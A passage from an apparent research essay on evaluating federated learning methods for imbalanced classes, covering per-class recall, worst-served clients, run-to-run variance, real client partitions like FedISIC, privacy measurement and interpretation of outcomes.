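The main result should be recall for each class, the share of its examples that the model correctly identifies, rather than overall accuracy. Of nine specialised methods surveyed in *FedLTLib*, five were originally evaluated mainly on overall accuracy. *FedLTLib* also found that FedGraB and FedLoGe could raise overall accuracy while making results worse for clients whose common classes are rare in the federation, which is a reason to report results for the worst-served clients too.

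A client with few test examples can score badly by chance. If 100 clients each have 20 test examples and the model's true accuracy is 80% for all of them, about one client will score 55% or lower. Researchers can keep this from distorting their results by using half of each client's test data to identify the worst-served clients and the other half to measure their accuracy.

If the purpose is group fairness, the test needs data with real sensitive attributes. The researchers should choose a fairness criterion before they see the results, and report the global gap, each client's local gap, and the number of people used to calculate each figure.

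Three runs, as in the FedCC experiments, are too few to detect small differences between methods. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two methods has a margin of error of about 2.3 points with three runs each, and 0.6 with twenty. Results on rare classes usually vary more, as Shuai and colleagues found. Using the same starting model and the same division of data for all methods within a repetition removes some of this variation. Researchers should change both the starting model and the division from one repetition to the next.

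Researchers should also publish the table of clients and class counts, because descriptions such as "non-i.i.d." or a single Dirichlet parameter don't specify how many examples of each class each client has. Some methods in *FedLTLib* came from studies where the pooled data was balanced, and others from studies where it was imbalanced. A good test would include clients with different class proportions but balanced overall totals, clients with the same proportions but imbalanced totals, and both problems together.

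At least one division of the data among clients should come from real data holders, as in the skin-image collection FedISIC. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) gives the class shares for FedISIC's six clients. One client holds more than half of the images, another has 94% of its images in one class, and a third has only three of the eight classes. By these figures, the most common class overall has about 50 times as many images as the rarest.

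Privacy needs to be measured separately. Researchers could run a label-inference attack against the versions with and without reported counts, and report how much of a client's profile the attack recovers from each.

### Reading the results

If recall on a rare class stays low even with central training, there are probably too few distinct examples, and better use of the counts won't solve that. If central training succeeds but the run with exact counts fails, drift during local training is the more likely cause, and fewer local steps should help.

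If exact counts help but noisy ones don't, the noise is probably too large for the smallest classes. The server could collect totals across clients instead of a profile from each one, or wait until more clients have joined. If estimated counts don't help either, the estimates may be missing the same rare classes, which is worth checking.

If average recall rises but results get worse at a few clients, that suggests the server is neglecting them. If those clients do badly even on classes that the model recognises well at other clients, the label shift assumption probably doesn't hold, and label counts can't describe how their data differs.

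If recall becomes more even across classes but the gap between women and men stays the same, the server has balanced the wrong counts and needs counts for each combination of group and label. If the global gap closes while local gaps widen, the groups are probably spread unevenly across clients, and the federation has to decide how much of each gap to accept.
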